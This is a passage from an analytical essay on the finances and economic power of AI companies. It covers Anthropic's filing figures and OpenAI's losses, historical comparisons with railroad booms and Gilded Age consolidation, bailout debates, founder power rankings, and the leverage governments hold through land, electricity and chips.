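Most of the $80 billion loss that Zuckerman cites in Prospect came from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026.

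| | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $60.4 billion |

The operating loss is more useful because it compares sales with the cost of running the business. On that measure Anthropic nearly breaks even, while OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. The OpenAI figures deserve more caution because they come from Cape Fear Advisors, while Anthropic's come from its filings. Both companies may still have promised more than they can pay. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion on its contracts within 12 months, and hundreds of billions after that. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised about $105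 billion more. That is enough to make contract payments at the same rate for roughly three years, even if its sales only cover its other costs.

Before the filing, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances mostly from leaks. The filing disclosed that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and that between 5 and 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules. The public learned Standard Oil's profits in detail only in 1907, from testimony in the government's lawsuit.

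OpenAI has not yet had to publish as much. It filed confidentially in June and expects to list by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Altman had said in September that it would not list this year, citing AI safety. Google and Meta have published accounts for years, but those accounts combine AI with advertising, so investors will learn more about the cost of AI from Anthropic's reports.

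Public shareholders can't do much with this information except sell. Anthropic's stock closed its first day 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), but a week later it was below the offer price (Fat Tail Daily, *Off the Rails*, 2026). A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay researchers in stock, which could slow the company down, but it doesn't give investors the votes to replace the company's leaders.

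### If the boom ends

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on data centers will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year over eight years. Railroad spending averaged less, 2.24 percent a year, but lasted 20 years. The railroads' total was therefore larger, at about 45 percent of one year's GDP compared with a projected total of about 29 percent for data centers. If companies built only half of what he projects, the yearly rate for data centers would also fall below the railroads'.

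Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI revenue would still have to reach $3.5 trillion in 2032, or 8.8 percent of GDP, for investors to get their money back. That is roughly what Americans spend on food, according to Prospect. The fiber-optic boom around 2000 cost only 1.1 percent of GDP, and it ended with several bankruptcies and a 96 percent fall in prices on routes between New York and London.

By the usual count, 89 of 364 railroads, or about a quarter, went bust in the Panic of 1873, not most of them, as Fat Tail Daily claims. The parallel with the AI boom still makes the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed nervous, according to WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026).

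Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Gilded Age history supports this warning. In the depression that followed 1873, Rockefeller bought refineries from owners who could not hold out. In the 1880s the new West Shore Railroad fought a fare war with the New York Central and went bankrupt, and the Central took it over in a deal that Morgan arranged. Another panic in 1893 bankrupted railroads with about a quarter of the country's track, and Morgan combined many of the southern ones into the Southern Railway. Much of the consolidation that Kshirsagar describes came after this second panic.

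An AI bust might help the strongest companies even more. Kshirsagar points out that track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, so a bankrupt railroad left something that a newcomer could buy cheaply. He gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years and thinks only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough steady cash to keep replacing them. He probably underestimates how long the equipment lasts. Those companies depreciate their servers over five or six years, and buildings and grid connections last much longer.

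The companies most vulnerable to a takeover would be those that lose money and can't raise more. Anthropic has plenty of cash, and no one can buy it without its founders' consent. OpenAI looks more vulnerable. A competitor buying a failing company would have a legal argument, because the Supreme Court has allowed such acquisitions since 1930. Theodore Roosevelt accepted similar reasoning when he let U.S. Steel buy Tennessee Coal in 1907.

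The government might rescue the companies instead. Krugman argues in *After the Bubble Bursts* that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. By Sharma's figures, the seven largest technology companies make up about 35 percent of the S&P 500, so their losses would reach many retirement accounts. Politicians would face strong pressure to act.

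Opponents want Congress to decide before that happens. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was "arguably already underway" and asked for closer oversight of companies' opaque financing of data centers. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urges lawmakers to prepare now to refuse bailout demands. Preparation has a mixed record. After 2008 Congress set up a council to identify institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system. In 2023 the government still protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on any such list, as a speaker recalls in Tech Policy Press' *What to do if the AI bubble bursts*.

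Opponents of a rescue have the better case on the companies themselves. An AI company has no depositors who need immediate access to their savings, and the government could help people who lose their jobs without saving the shareholders. But a rescue does not have to strengthen a company. In 2009 the Obama administration made General Motors replace its chief executive as a condition of aid and took about 60 percent of the stock.

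A government that owns shares in a company can lose money by restraining it. In 1872 newspapers reported that Congressman Oakes Ames had sold colleagues cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the firm that built the Union Pacific Railroad, while Congress was overseeing the line. Sharma objects to recent proposals for the government to take stakes in AI companies, mostly because such stakes would shield investors from risk.

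The companies could also turn to the government as a customer. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American developers might survive a crash by shifting from chatbots toward autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. This would leave them poorer but make the government more dependent on them.

### How the founders rank against earlier tycoons

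The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* tries to measure the power of individual owners. It picks the five people who did most to control and spread each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railroads to the internet. It scores them on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth, and how firmly they controlled their companies. To make different periods comparable, it adjusts the figures for the size of the economy or population at the time.

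Henry Ford ranks first. In 1925 his family owned all of his company, which employed about 0.15 percent of the American population. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, ranks fourth. Musk is eighth, mostly because of cars and rockets, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is eleventh, mostly because of social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are in the bottom half because they employ few people and have much less control than Ford had. Altman's board briefly removed him, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis reports to a superior.

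The Economist admits that the control score is subjective and that its data on early tycoons are poor, partly because they often disguised their fortunes. It also notes that it compares the AI founders at an early stage with other men at their peak. Given the filing, Amodei should get a higher control score than his small stake suggests, because he and six co-founders can outvote everyone else if they agree with one another.

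The ranking measures economic weight better than political power. Ford lost a race for the US Senate in 1918, and in 1941 he had to recognize the auto workers' union after years of resisting it. Amodei scores lower partly because Anthropic employs a share of the population about a hundredth as large as Ford's, but the smaller workforce also makes the company's power easier to entrench, since far fewer people could stop it by refusing to work.

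### Land, electricity and chips

AI companies need buildings that anyone can find. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center needed only a thermal camera flown over xAI's data center in Memphis to find 33 gas turbines running, though the company had applied for a permit for 15. The county granted that permit in July, but xAI also arranged to generate power a few miles away in Mississippi, where the county could not regulate its turbines.

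Data centers are also easy to tax, although many states have chosen to give them tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up $928 million in fiscal 2023 by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Its legislature could recover much of that revenue by ending the exemption, without passing a law about AI.

Governments can act faster by restricting access to electricity. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, and in 2026 the state paused grid approvals. Such a pause can delay a data center for months without officials having to prove that a model is dangerous. The delay lengthens a company's doubling time, which matters as much for limiting entrenchment as speeding up the courts would.

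Local opposition can have the same effect. Data Center Watch, a research group, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, and voters have since passed almost every ballot measure against data centers. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large project, and the developer then looked for power and water outside the city. Residents usually object to noise, water use and electricity bills, so a company that pays for its own power and moves somewhere with fewer people can satisfy most of them without changing its AI.

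Chips are the hardest of these supplies to replace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The US government has limited exports of the best chips since 2022. In June 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart report, the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the order within weeks, after informal talks. The episode shows that a president can act quickly against an AI company, and that the public may learn little about the terms on which he stops.

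Few companies own the computers. Wheeler said in late 2025 that three companies control two-thirds of American cloud computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A regulator would have few companies to supervise, but they would have a lot of money to spend on resisting regulation.

Railroads were as fixed in place as data centers, but they gave local governments more bargaining power. A railroad had to run through Iowa to serve Iowans, so Iowa could tax its track and, until *Wabash*, set many of its rates. An AI company can serve Iowans from a building in another state or country. A town can block a data center, and enough towns acting together could slow a company down, but this gives them no influence over how the model behaves.
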